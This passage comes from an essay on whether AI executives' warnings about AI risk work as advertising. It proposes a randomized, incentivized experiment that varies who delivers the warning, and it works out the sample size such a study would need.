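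The backlash doesn't prove that the warnings were honest either, because they could have been advertising that failed. The executives' expectations when they spoke are better evidence of their motives. AI chief executives already knew in March 2026 that the public was hostile, and Axios reported that they felt "lost and divided" about how to offer a more uplifting message. Those who issued the September warnings therefore had good reason to expect that they would frighten people, and a company thinking only of sales would have looked for a more cheerful message.

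### An experiment that would help

None of these experiments had people spend or invest money after hearing a lab's warning. A direct test would use one real model and give everyone the same description of its abilities. Researchers would randomly assign people to read that the model is dangerous, that it is beneficial, or neither. Half of each group would be told that the text came from the lab's chief executive, and the other half that it came from an independent scientist. *Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) has already varied the speaker in this way with 635 Chinese adults, comparing AI companies with scientists, governments and others. However, it measured trust and fear, not purchases.

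Participants should make choices that have real consequences. They could choose between a subscription to the model and a smaller sum in cash, divide $100 between shares in the lab and a general fund, and decide whether to send their representative a message for or against a licensing law. The researchers would carry out a random selection of these choices, so that people had a reason to answer honestly. The study would need separate samples of consumers, managers who buy software, and private investors.

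The effects may be small, so the groups must be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, each needs about

15.7 ÷ *d*²

people. For a difference of 0.1, that is about 1,570 in each group, or 9,400 for the six groups in one sample. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more people than that for their three studies, so a test on consumers is affordable, though finding enough managers and investors would be harder.

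If the warning made people more willing to buy and invest, mainly when it came from the lab, the advertising argument would have the support it now lacks. If it put buyers off but attracted investors, critics could focus on what labs say before raising money rather than on advertising in general. The survey would miss the largest investors, because pension funds and technology companies do not fill in surveys. These investors have also usually seen the lab's accounts before they read its essays.
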